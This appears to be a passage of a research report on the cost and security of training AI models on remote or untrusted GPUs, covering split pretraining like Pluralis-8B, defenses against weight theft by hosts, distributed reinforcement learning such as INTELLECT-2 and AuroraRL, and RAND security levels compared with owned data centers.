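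The receiver recovers X exactly, apart from rounding, because the layers cannot produce anything outside the k directions. This restriction may limit what the model can learn. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable weights, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. *Subspace Networks* (2025), the company's paper on the method, claims that the method cuts communication by up to 100 times and lets a model train over 80 Mbps connections with no loss of learning compared with data-center links. Pluralis-8B does not test the last claim, because its reference run had the same restriction.

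Slow links delay larger models proportionally less. In a stage with L layers of width d, the arithmetic per token grows with L × d², but the data sent per token grows only with d. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the arithmetic and doubles the traffic, so a GPU of the same speed needs half the bandwidth. But a larger model also needs more memory, and if the developer has to add stages to fit it, each text crosses the internet more times, which offsets part of the gain.

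### Three runs

| Run | Date | Training tokens | Outside participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion | More than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B | 14 May to 23 June 2026 | 500 billion | 330 machines, about 60 at a time |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion | Not stated |

The figures for Node0 and Pluralis-13B come from Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* and Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. The latter gives a slightly higher total for Pluralis-8B, 531.8 billion tokens. Avraham and colleagues count only 330 contributor machines in the June run, although Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes it as using thousands of GPUs.

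Pluralis-8B is the best documented of the three. Its training used about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixteenth of the Covenant-72B run. RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards were used in 55% of the contributors' machines, and the rest used professional or data-center cards. Training continued as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

Few of these machines were ordinary home computers. Contributors needed a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory, a download speed of 200 Mbps and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, which suggests a server. Pluralis says its runs combine home GPUs with machines from cloud providers and GPU marketplaces. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor might have to send and receive 113 Mbps, about twice the average home upload speed in the United States.

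The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 per TFLOP/s of the GPUs' combined peak speed. According to Pluralis, a server with eight H100s reached 6.74 when training Llama 3.1 8B, a similar but unrestricted model. The run was therefore about 63% as efficient. Delay seems to have mattered more than bandwidth, since contributors with connections faster than 200 Mbps did no more work on average. GPUs in the middle stages were busy less than half the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare capacity there in case machines left.

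The learning loss is harder to measure. Avraham and colleagues ran a reference version in a cluster for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and its prediction error was slightly lower, but they do not quantify the gap. The reference also used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the gap would show only the effect of unreliable and unequal machines. An e_sync of 0.63 is therefore probably optimistic. That figure already covers interruptions, so e_avail is left out.

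Pluralis also supplied much of the computing. It ran the first and last stages alone, on 24 GPUs that made up 30% of the combined peak speed. It also ran four GPUs in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 GPUs were as fast as the other 24, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the combined peak speed.

### Making stolen parts incompatible

Splitting a model does not by itself prevent theft, because a host could repeatedly leave and rejoin under a new name, receiving different stages until it had collected them all. To prevent this, Long and colleagues propose repeatedly changing the weights so that stages copied at different times do not work together.

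Suppose activations leave one stage through a matrix A and enter the next through a matrix B. The two machines choose a random invertible matrix T, then replace A with A × T and B with T⁻¹ × B. The model's output stays the same because the changes cancel:

(A × T) × (T⁻¹ × B) = A × B

The machines then delete T and later repeat the procedure with a new one. If a thief copies A before several changes and B after them, the two no longer match. To join them, the thief would need the product of all the T matrices used in between. A machine has access to T during a change, so parts copied one change apart can still be joined. New machines therefore have to wait for two changes before they start work.

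The defense added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use with a change every 100 training steps. GPT-2 models trained with it reached almost exactly the same error as models trained without it. But Long and colleagues simulated everything on single machines.

They also had to use the Muon optimizer, because the defense does not work with AdamW, the more common optimizer used to train Pluralis-8B. The published defense therefore could not have protected that run. Pluralis has since found that models trained with Muon also develop the kind of structure its compression exploits. Combining the compression with the defense would still take work, because the compression relies on fixed directions that all machines share, while the defense keeps changing how the activations are represented.

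### What it costs to reassemble the model

Long and colleagues tested what a thief could do with every part of a model with about 1 billion weights, if the parts were copied at different points in training. The assembled model was initially no better than a random one. Training it further to a moderate quality took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach that quality from scratch, and for a higher quality the figure was about 80%.

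At the same rates, reassembling the model from the $8.4 million run of 10^25 FLOP would still cost a thief $5 million to $6.7 million. Long and colleagues argue that an individual attacker probably couldn't afford even 10% of the original computing. This is less reassuring for a closed developer, because its likeliest thieves include rival companies that can afford a training run.

A real attack might also be cheaper than the test suggests. Long and colleagues made every layer incompatible with the next. Pluralis-8B has only six boundaries between stages, and the layers within each stage still fit together. Long and colleagues also do not report an attack that leaves the stolen layers unchanged and learns only the missing matrix at each boundary. For Pluralis-8B, those six matrices would contain about 157 million numbers, less than 2% of the model's weights.

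### One host with many machines

The defense assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls only a small share of the machines, p. Long and colleagues assume random assignment and derive the chance that an attacker reaches all S stages within three consecutive changes, when each stage has R copies:

chance = (1 − (1 − p)^(3R))^S

The table applies this to a layout similar to Pluralis-8B's, with seven stages and 16 copies of each.

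| Attacker's share of the machines | Chance within three changes | Chance within 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 2 million |
| 1% | 0.12% | 70% |
| 10% | 96% | almost certain |

Protection therefore depends heavily on having many small hosts. A commercial supplier could easily own 10% of the machines in a run of this size.

Pluralis replies that the protocol can do better than random assignment. It can keep each machine in the same stage, favor machines that have waited longest, and limit each participant to a single stage. The last rule would stop a large host from collecting the whole model, but only if the developer knows who owns each machine, and vetted hosts cost more.

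Hosts who pool their parts are a greater problem. If one host in each stage copies its weights at the same moment, the parts fit together and the defense has no effect. Seven of the 112 machines would be enough, so the attack could work even if most hosts were honest. A developer could keep the first and last stages on its own machines, as Pluralis did. Colluding hosts would then get 20 of Pluralis-8B's 32 layers and have to train replacements for the rest. Long and colleagues recognize this kind of attack but do not measure its cost.

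### What the activations and training data reveal

A thief can use activations to recover the missing matrix. If the same input passes a boundary at two times, and the stages before the boundary have not otherwise changed, the later activations equal the earlier ones multiplied by that matrix. With enough of these pairs, the thief can solve for the matrix with very little computation.

Long and colleagues reply that identical inputs are very unlikely and that the weights change during training. A thief who controls an earlier stage could send the same false activations both times, but Long and colleagues expect the protocol to detect this by comparing each machine's output with its past output and with that of other copies of the stage. Such checks are still in development. Snewin says the Node0 run verified only that participants were using the right code. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a way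 to check the work of each stage.

The compression also lets every host read the training text, because a host must know which tokens it is processing to calculate P. Hosts can also see the design of their own layers and the training settings. Pluralis can accept this exposure, but it is unacceptable for a developer that wants to hide its data and methods.

### Whether the developer gets a complete model

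Pluralis ultimately wants nobody to hold all the weights. Customers would pay to use the model through the network, and the participants would share the revenue. A closed developer, however, needs a complete copy, which the method allows. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved the weights to cloud storage every 500 steps, so it could assemble the whole model. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralized and depended on Pluralis's machines.

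A closed developer could use the same arrangement, but it would have to guard the saved copies. New contributors download their stage from those copies, so each contributor must have access to only its own stage.

### The effective price

Splitting a model allows the use of gaming cards, which TEEs exclude, although NVIDIA's licence terms would still apply. If e_sync is 0.63 and the changing matrices add 1.6%, the combined efficiency is 0.62. The table uses the earlier Chinese rental prices for gaming cards. Its last row follows Pluralis' argument that an idle RTX 4090 costs its owner only electricity, at 6 to 7 cents an hour, compared with $2.40 for an H100. The last two columns assume that the developer pays the cluster price for the share of computing it supplies itself.

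| Hosts' machines | Price ratio | Effective price if hosts supply everything (cluster = 1) | Developer supplies 30% | Developer supplies 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, rented | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| RTX 5090, rented | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| RTX 4090, electricity only | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 1.01 |

At market rents, split training on gaming cards costs more than the cluster in every case, even before counting any learning loss or the cluster's own security. It becomes much cheaper only if hosts charge little more than the cost of their electricity and the developer supplies a small part of the computing. Avraham and colleagues expect the last stage, the heaviest in Pluralis-8B, to be a smaller share of the work in larger models, which would help. But hosts have little reason to accept such low rates when they could rent out the same cards at market prices.

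A developer could also split the model across hosts that do have TEEs. This rules out the gaming cards, but it gets around the limit of about 70 billion weights on a protected server with eight H200s. A host who breaks into one TEE also gets only one stage. Suppose again that each of 112 machines has an independent 1% chance of having its weights stolen. If every machine holds the whole model, the chance that the model is stolen is 68%. If the model is split into seven stages, the chance that at least one copy of every stage is stolen is about 1 in 600,000. The real risk would be higher, since a flaw in one type of processor could expose many hosts at once. At Phala's reserved H100 price and an e_conf of 0.82, splitting the model across TEEs would cost about 41% more than the cluster.

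## Reinforcement learning on remote GPUs: AuroraRL and INTELLECT-2

The runs described so far were pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the computing, and remote machines can do it without exchanging gradients.

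### Separating answers from training

A common method called GRPO repeats these steps:

1. The generating machines load the current weights.
2. They write a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16.
3. A program scores each answer, for example by checking a mathematical result or running code against tests.
4. The training machines compare each score with the group's average and adjust the weights to make the better answers more likely.
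5. They send the new weights to the generating machines.

Each answer depends only on the question and the weights, so the machines generating answers don't need to communicate with each other. The training machines still have to combine gradients over fast links. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept training in a fixed cluster and moved only generation to spot machines. When the same GPUs did both jobs, generation took up to 73% of the time.

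Generation and training also need different things from a GPU. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that memory speed mainly limits generation, while training needs fast arithmetic. The price per unit of peak computing power is therefore a less reliable guide to the cost of generation.

The answers are text and take up little space, but a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB, and every machine that generates answers needs the new weights after each step. Sending them over a 1-gigabit-per-second link takes 128 seconds, almost three times as long as generating the answers in one of AuroraRL's examples.

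### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, tested this division of work on a large scale in 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how a trusted cluster trained a 32-billion-weight model while outside contributors' machines wrote the answers. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part.

Generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training, partly because the team discarded any group of answers that all got the same score. The model can't learn from such groups. Harder questions produce more of them, so Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of compute to grow.

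Sending the 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average. To avoid waiting, the generating machines used weights from two steps earlier while training continued. A training step took about 22 minutes, and the next answers were usually ready by the time it ended, so the training GPUs were rarely idle.

INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on its starting model, QwQ-32B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose from 76.6 to 78.8, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

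Studies disagree about how outdated the weights can be. In a test with a 1.5-billion-weight model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a delay of up to four steps did no harm. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found little effect up to six steps but unstable training at 11. In the AuroraRL experiments, however, a 4-billion-weight model scored 73% on AIME 2024 with a one-step delay and only 63% with a four-step delay. A one-step delay is therefore safer, but it requires much faster delivery of the weights.

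### Sending only the changes

*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this by sending only the weights that have changed, usually 1–3% of them per step in the models tested.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) attribute this to rounding. The training machines store weights as 32-bit numbers, but the generating machines use a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. A change shows up in that format only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, while a typical training step changes the weight by about 0.000003. It would take about 13 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit value.

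AuroraRL uses this as follows:

1. The training cluster compares the new 16-bit weights with the previous ones and lists the differences.
2. It records each position as the distance from the previous one, which usually fits in a single byte.
3. It sends the list in pieces over several connections, starting before the list is complete.
4. One machine in each region receives the pieces and forwards them to the others there.
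5. The generating machines continue with the old weights during the download and switch between batches.

The remote GPUs end up with exactly the same weights as if they had downloaded a full copy. For an 8-billion-weight model, the update shrank from 15.6 GB to 202 MB and took 2.9 seconds to travel from the United States to Canada.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, used a similar method to train a much larger model, with about a trillion weights. Another company, Fireworks AI, generated the answers in the United States and Europe during training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts each update at a few gigabytes. Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think* gives a larger average of 20.3 GiB in its example, which is 2% of the full model.

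### Measured speed and list prices

Ruan and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. They used 2 to 6 H100s in the United States for training and 4 to 12 A100s in Canada for generation, connected at 500 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. AuroraRL processed 2.4 to 9.5 times as many tokens per second as a system that sent full copies of the weights.

AuroraRL was also only 1.3–8.9% slower than an ideal single data center. The data center's speed is an estimate, calculated by replacing the transfer times in AuroraRL's measured timings with those of a fast network. In a separate test, spreading four generating GPUs over four data centers instead of one lowered throughput by 13.7%.

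The prices are sellers' list prices, mostly from January 2026:

| 16 rented GPUs | Price per hour | Price per GPU-hour | Minimum rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in a fast AWS cluster | $32 | $2.00 | 24 hours |
| H100s in a fast Lambda cluster | $38 | $2.38 | 1 week |
| 8 H100s at Hyperbolic, 8 at Hyperstack | $27 | $1.69 | 1 hour |
| 8 H100s at Hyperbolic, 8 A100s at Lambda | $26 | $1.63 | 1 hour |
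| Spot H100s at Google Cloud | about $64 | $4.00 | 1 hour |

The H100s from two clouds cost 16% less than the AWS cluster and 29% less than Lambda's. The mix of H100s and A100s is cheaper per GPU than the AWS cluster but 8% more expensive for equivalent compute. Ruan and colleagues count two A100s as one H100 for this work, so the mix's 16 GPUs are equivalent to 12 H100s and cost $2.17 per H100-equivalent.

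They then combined speeds and prices for two models:

| Model | Setup | Tokens per second | Price per hour | Million tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4 H100s and 8 A100s, scattered | 15,900, measured | $15.88 | 3.60 |
| 8 billion weights | 8 H100s, one cluster | 16,500, calculated | $19.92 | 2.99 |
| 14 billion weights | 6 H100s and 12 A100s, scattered | 14,000, measured | $23.82 | 2.12 |
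| 14 billion weights | 16 H100s, one cluster | 14,800, calculated | $39.84 | 1.33 |

The scattered GPUs produce 1.21 times as many tokens per dollar for the smaller model and 1.59 times as many for the larger one, savings of 17% and 37%. The 37% figure is too high for a large developer. The scattered setup is equivalent to 12 H100s, but the cluster is sold in blocks of eight, so the comparison includes the cost of 16 H100s but no output from the extra four. If the cluster cost only as much as 12 H100s, the advantage would fall to 1.19 times, a saving of 16%. Some of that saving also comes from using cheaper GPUs for training, which a closed developer would probably keep in its own cluster.

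### Why larger savings shrink

Song and colleagues cut costs by 33–36% by using RTX 5090 gaming cards for generation, at $0.35 an hour each, instead of doing everything on A100s at $3.06. Compared with a system that already used separate H100s for generation, the saving on a 32-billion-weight model was only 4.6%. Ten H100s, at $29 an hour in total, were replaced by 76 gaming cards at $26.60. At the one-year contract price of $2.40 each, the H100s would have cost $24, less than the gaming cards. The gaming cards also lack hardware protection.

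Wu and colleagues report 28–49% more tokens per dollar from spot H100s. But they compare an average spot price of $2.66 per GPU-hour with an on-demand price of $10.47, a ratio of 0.25. At the central price ratio of 0.7, their best result would shrink from 49% to roughly 4%. They also replayed recorded spot interruptions on ordinary rented machines instead of using real spot capacity.

Idle time can reduce the savings further. *Spotlight* (2026) describes how spot GPUs sit idle during training if all the outputs finish at about the same time, as happens with image models. Language models' outputs vary in length, so training can begin on the short ones while other machines finish the long ones.

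### The saving with protection

Protection costs less here than in pretraining because the remote machines only do inference, which it slows by 1–3% if the software is well configured. Suppose generation makes up 80% of the cost of reinforcement learning, as INTELLECT-2's fourfold ratio implies if cost follows computing. If only generation moves to protected remote GPUs and runs 3% slower, then:

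total cost = 0.2 + 0.8 × price ratio / 0.97

Phala's reserved H100s, which include protection, had a price ratio of 0.73, which brings the total to 0.80, a saving of 20%. If the remote setup also lowers overall throughput by 5%, roughly the larger of the two losses in AuroraRL's cost comparison, the saving falls to 16%.

| Remote H100s and baseline | Price ratio | Total cost (cluster = 1) | Total with 5% lower throughput |
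|---|---|---|---|
| Two clouds, against Lambda's cluster, unprotected prices | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Phala reserved, against Sarı's reserved median | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Two clouds, against AWS's cluster, unprotected prices | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Phala on demand, against Sarı's reserved median | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The slowdown in this example is measured, but all the price ratios come from list prices. A 10% surcharge for protection, like Google Cloud's, would turn the 6% saving in the third row into a 2% loss. Poorly adapted software could also eliminate the savings, since with the 34–39% slowdown measured for one such inference program, even Phala's reserved GPUs would cost more than the cluster.

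Still, the result is better than for pretraining, where the same Phala GPUs were 10% more expensive than a cluster. Memory is also less of a problem, because generation needs about 2 bytes per weight, while training needs about 16. A protected server with eight H200s could hold a model of up to about 560 billion weights for generation, before counting the memory for answers in progress, compared with about 70 billion for training.

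The saving applies only to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning made up half of a developer's training costs, a 16% saving would lower the total by 8%.

### More copies to steal

Every independent generating machine needs a complete, current copy of the weights. INTELLECT-2's relay servers also kept the last five versions. As in the Covenant-72B run, sending only the changes does not help keep the weights secret.

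The copies are also more valuable than those from early in pretraining, because the model has already learned most of what it knows and a thief could use it immediately.

At the 1% risk per host assumed earlier, the chance of at least one theft would be 4% with four hosts, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 800. A closed developer would therefore prefer a few large, vetted hosts, but these tend to charge more. Cursor's run used only three or four clusters at a time, according to Fireworks AI. Cursor also had less to lose than a developer that trains from scratch, because it started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights were already public.

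A closed developer could keep its scoring method secret by scoring answers in its own cluster. In INTELLECT-2, the contributors' machines both generated and scored the answers, but answers are small enough to send back for scoring. The hosts would still handle the questions and answers, which also need protection because a rival could use them to train its own model.

### Checking the answers

A dishonest host could save money by using a smaller model or cutting answers short. INTELLECT-2 guarded against this with the TOPLOC method. While writing an answer, the host's machine records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. The validator processes all the tokens at once, so checking an answer is up to 100 times faster than writing it. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports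 that the method needs much less memory than earlier methods and works with any model without extra training.

Other tests checked for answers that ended suspiciously early and for signs that a smaller model had generated the text. The system also assigned the questions, so hosts could not pick easy ones. It removed hosts whose answers failed the checks.

Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. Checking every answer would add at least another 1% in computing, although INTELLECT-2 avoided most of that by checking a random sample. In the Phala example, a total overhead of 2% would reduce the saving from 16% to about 14%.

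A developer that already relies on attestation may not need all these checks. Random checks would still help catch a host that had broken its TEE to return false answers, but not one that copied the weights and kept returning correct answers.

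## The alternative: a developer's own secured data center

Most of the price ratios calculated so far compare remote GPUs with rented clusters, whose prices include the seller's profit. A developer that trains all year can own its cluster or lease one for years. In cost models, owning a GPU is so much cheaper than renting one at market rates that most remote GPUs cost more than the developer's own, even before counting losses from slow links or protection.

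### What an owned GPU costs per hour

Epoch AI models a hyperscaler's US data center with 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment. The data center uses NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks, each holding 72 GPUs of the B200's generation. The total cost is $8.5 billion a year. Servers make up 60% of that and energy about 7%, according to theCUBE Research. The remaining third pays for networking, the building, maintenance, staff, land, water and taxes.

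The hourly cost per GPU depends on how many racks a gigawatt supports. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) assumes 8,000 racks, or 576,000 GPUs, which works out to $1.68 per GPU-hour. At $3 million per rack, Epoch AI's figure for server spending would cover only about 7,100 racks, which would raise the cost to $1.90.

The estimate of a single rack's cost in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) leads to a similar result. The table gives the paper's figures as hourly costs, based on Epoch AI's assumptions about equipment lifetimes and the cost of capital. Under these assumptions, the yearly cost is 24% of the purchase price for servers and 13% for buildings.

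| Item | Cost per rack | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Server rack, including the GPUs | $3.0 million | $1.14 |
| Land, building, electrical systems and cooling | $1.5 million | $0.31 |
| Electricity, maintenance and other running costs | $0.2 million a year | $0.32 |
| Total | | $1.77 |

At Epoch AI's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, power accounts for about 11 cents of the total. The purchase costs do not list the network between racks separately. Lyceum, a computing vendor, cites a cost model in which such links make up 9–13% of the cost of a training run, which would add roughly 20 cents. A reasonable estimate for an owned GPU of this type is therefore about $1.90 an hour. In October 2025, the large clouds charged $10.50 to $16.00 an hour for the same GPU on demand.

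An earlier version of Epoch AI's model, which used H100s, gave a cost of $10.8 million per megawatt per year. NVIDIA rates an eight-GPU H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, so a megawatt supports about 784 GPUs, which works out to $1.57 per GPU per hour.

Lium's November price of $1.79 is 14% above that figure, and Spheron's spot price is 40% above it. The cheapest B200s in April, at $3.77, cost about twice as much as owned ones. Only the interruptible H100s on Vast.ai, at $0.95 in June, were clearly cheaper than owning, by 39%. The Chinese leases of four to five years cost about $1.95 per H100-hour, or 24% more than owning.

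These ownership costs come from models and depend heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI's total rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A three-year life would raise the H100 figure to about $2.40, the same as the price of a one-year contract in April.

An owner also pays for GPUs that sit idle. With the losses estimated earlier, Phala's protected H100s have an effective price of $3.58 an hour. Owning H100s is cheaper than that if they are busy more than 44% of the time. A company that trains one model for 4.5 months and then has no use for the chips would not reach 44% unless it could rent them out. The large AI companies, which are short of GPUs, easily exceed it.

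### RAND's security levels

The cluster also has to be secure, and the usual standard comes from the research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024) defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
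| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A remote host resembles the insiders in SL3, because it has legitimate control of the machine and can open the case. A developer that rents from strangers therefore faces an SL3 threat from the start. But its own data center may not be much more secure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) found that no AI company met SL3 in mid-2025, so the prices developers were then paying for their clusters probably covered little of the security that the higher levels require.

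Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the top level in detail. Their draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer would have to:

- cut the network that holds its models off from all outside networks;
- build shielded facilities to US government standards for secret intelligence;
- vet staff in depth and require two people for critical operations;
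- allow only tested and signed code to run near the weights;
- limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

The draft also requires protection against physical attacks on the GPUs. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement. So a TEE on a stranger's premises would not meet SL5, though a developer could use one as an extra layer of security in its own building.

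### What the security costs

There appears to be no published estimate of s, the security surcharge, for any of the five levels. The closest figures are for whole facilities and for outside assessments. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. But 8,000 ordinary racks at $4.5 million each already cost $36 billion to deploy, so Nevo's figure doesn't show how much of the money would go to security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) loosely estimates that outside safety and security assessments cost from about $300,000 for a basic one to several million dollars a year for continuous access.

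Many security costs are nearly fixed, so s depends on the size of the cluster. Suppose a developer spends $3 million a year on such assessments. That is 0.04% of the cost of Epoch AI's 1 GW site, but about 20% of the cost of owning the 1,070 H100s that could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 4.5 months. Small developers can lower s by leasing space in a building whose guards also protect other tenants.

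Only part of a developer's security spending belongs in the comparison. A developer that trains on remote machines still has a complete copy of the model, because it has to check updates and save the weights. It still has to vet its staff, secure its offices and protect its methods, which RAND considers much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The surcharge s should cover only what the developer would save by not having the cluster, mainly the cost of guards, shielding and access controls there.

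Lost research speed may cost more than guards. Air gaps and code reviews slow experiments, and Nevo warns that a company that invests heavily in security will fall behind if its competitors do not. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that the weights, at least, are a good target for protection, and rejects the common view that protecting against state hackers would slow research too much to be worthwhile. No published measurement of the slowdown settles this disagreement, but the effect of a given slowdown on s can be calculated. If security adds 5% to a cluster's cost and wastes 20% of its useful time, the same work costs 1.05 / 0.80 = 1.31 times as much, equivalent to an s of 31%.

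The next table gives the s at which a secured cluster would cost as much as protected remote GPUs, using the same efficiencies as the Targon comparison (e_sync = 0.81 and e_conf = 0.82).

| Remote GPU | Developer's alternative | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Phala reserved, $2.38 | Posted reserved price, $3.26 | 10% |
| H100, Phala reserved, $2.38 | One-year contract, $2.40 | 49% |
| H100, Phala reserved, $2.38 | Long Chinese contract, $1.95 | 84% |
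| H100, Phala reserved, $2.38 | Owned, $1.57 | 128% |
| B200, cheapest in April, $3.77 before any charge for protection | Owned, about $1.90 | 199% |

A developer that would otherwise rent a cluster at posted prices could plausibly reach the first figure, which would make remote hosts cheaper. For a developer that owns its cluster, remote hosts would be cheaper only if security more than doubled the cluster's cost. Doubling the cost of Epoch AI's 1 GW site would add $8.5 billion a year, over eight times the attacker's entire budget in the SL5 draft.

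A developer may also want to use TEEs in its own cluster to limit what its employees or data-center staff can copy. The slowdown is then the same for both options, so e_conf cancels out of the cost comparison. Phala's H100s would cost 10% less than the posted reserved price but still 87% more than owned ones.

### Spreading a run without strangers

One reason to distribute a run is that no single site has enough power for it, but a developer can solve that by linking several of its own sites. Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW run would link 23 data centers near existing gas power plants that each have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together, the data centers would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

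The plan uses ordinary data parallelism with about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Sending the gradients of a model with 72 trillion weights around the network would take about 0.22 seconds, including 0.024 seconds for light to travel through the fiber. Even if the GPUs were idle during the exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer, so e_sync would be at least 0.95.

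The $410 million network would add little to the total cost, since the racks alone would cost about $150 billion. These figures are modelled, but smaller tests support the idea of training one model across distant data centers. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two sites 1,000 km apart.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, in which groups of chips never wait for each other, needs much less bandwidth. At every step, a central program collects copies of one of the model's 24 pieces from whichever groups are ready, averages the copies and sends the result back. The average gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. If a group fails, the others continue, and the failed group picks up the current model weights when it returns.

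Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports the following results, except for the 58%, which comes from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

| | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth for eight data centers | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second | Simulated |
| Useful time under frequent chip failures | 27%, or 58% if it can continue with fewer chips | 88% | Simulated |
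| Average benchmark accuracy | 64.4% | 64.1% | Measured |
| Relative speed across four US regions | 1 | More than 20 | Measured |

The last row comes from training a model with 12 billion weights over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It compares two methods on the same slow links, so it does not measure how much slower the run was than training on a single cluster.

The 88% figure assumes 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. With 150,000 chips, the figures are 98% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 88% for conventional training that can continue with fewer chips. A cluster of a few thousand chips would gain very little from Decoupled DiLoCo. A developer could also get this benefit inside a single building by dividing its chips into independent groups.

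The method can also combine old and new chips. In one test, Google used two generations of its own AI chips, and the slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest before the team added further speed differences. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when every group waited for the others and 100% when they did not. The average text score was about the same, at 54.4 with waiting and 55.3 without. The score held up only because the central program paused briefly to collect updates from more groups. Without that pause, it fell to 51.4. A developer can therefore keep using its older clusters instead of looking for outside hosts.

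The developer keeps control of linked sites, and they are large enough to make guards affordable. Even a 300-megawatt site costs about $2.5 billion a year to own and run, based on Epoch AI's cost figures.

The strictest security would still rule out most of this. The SL5 draft confines each system that holds weights to one building and limits the rate at which data can leave it. Anything larger must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under this rule. A few drives could hold the roughly 9 terabytes that a 0.84-gigabit-per-second link carries in a day, but nobody has demonstrated pretraining in which updates arrive a day late. In Google's tests, each piece of an update arrived within about two training steps. A developer that wants SL5 would probably have to use a single site, and training on remote hosts would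 be even further from meeting the standard.

### What developers choose

After training INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 across the internet, Prime Intellect chose a single cluster for INTELLECT-3. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes two months of training on 512 H200s connected by a 400-gigabit InfiniBand network. The team started with an open model of over 100 billion weights and improved it with example answers and reinforcement learning.

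During reinforcement learning, 44 of the 60 servers in use were generating answers, work that outside contributors had done for INTELLECT-2. Speed is one likely reason for bringing this work in-house. The servers switched to new weights while they were still writing answers, and without this, each step took more than twice as long. A full copy of the weights is at least 200 GB and would take 27 minutes to send over a 1-gigabit link, longer than the 25 minutes a whole step took. Sending only the changes, as AuroraRL does, would remove much of that delay. Secrecy cannot explain the choice, because Prime Intellect published the model.

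The largest companies spread training across multiple sites, but they use their own. Lockwood describes how Google connects groups of chips within and across data centers, and quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich as saying training across data centers is probably inevitable at the largest scale.

Anthropic relies heavily on other companies' computing, mostly under long contracts. It usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Its November 2026 securities filing lists about $895 billion in commitments, mainly for computing and infrastructure, with Broadcom, Google, SpaceX and Amazon as the largest suppliers. Anthropic can negotiate with these few large companies and hold them to a contract. But they still own or operate many of the machines, so "own data center" is often a loose description of how a leading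 developer trains.

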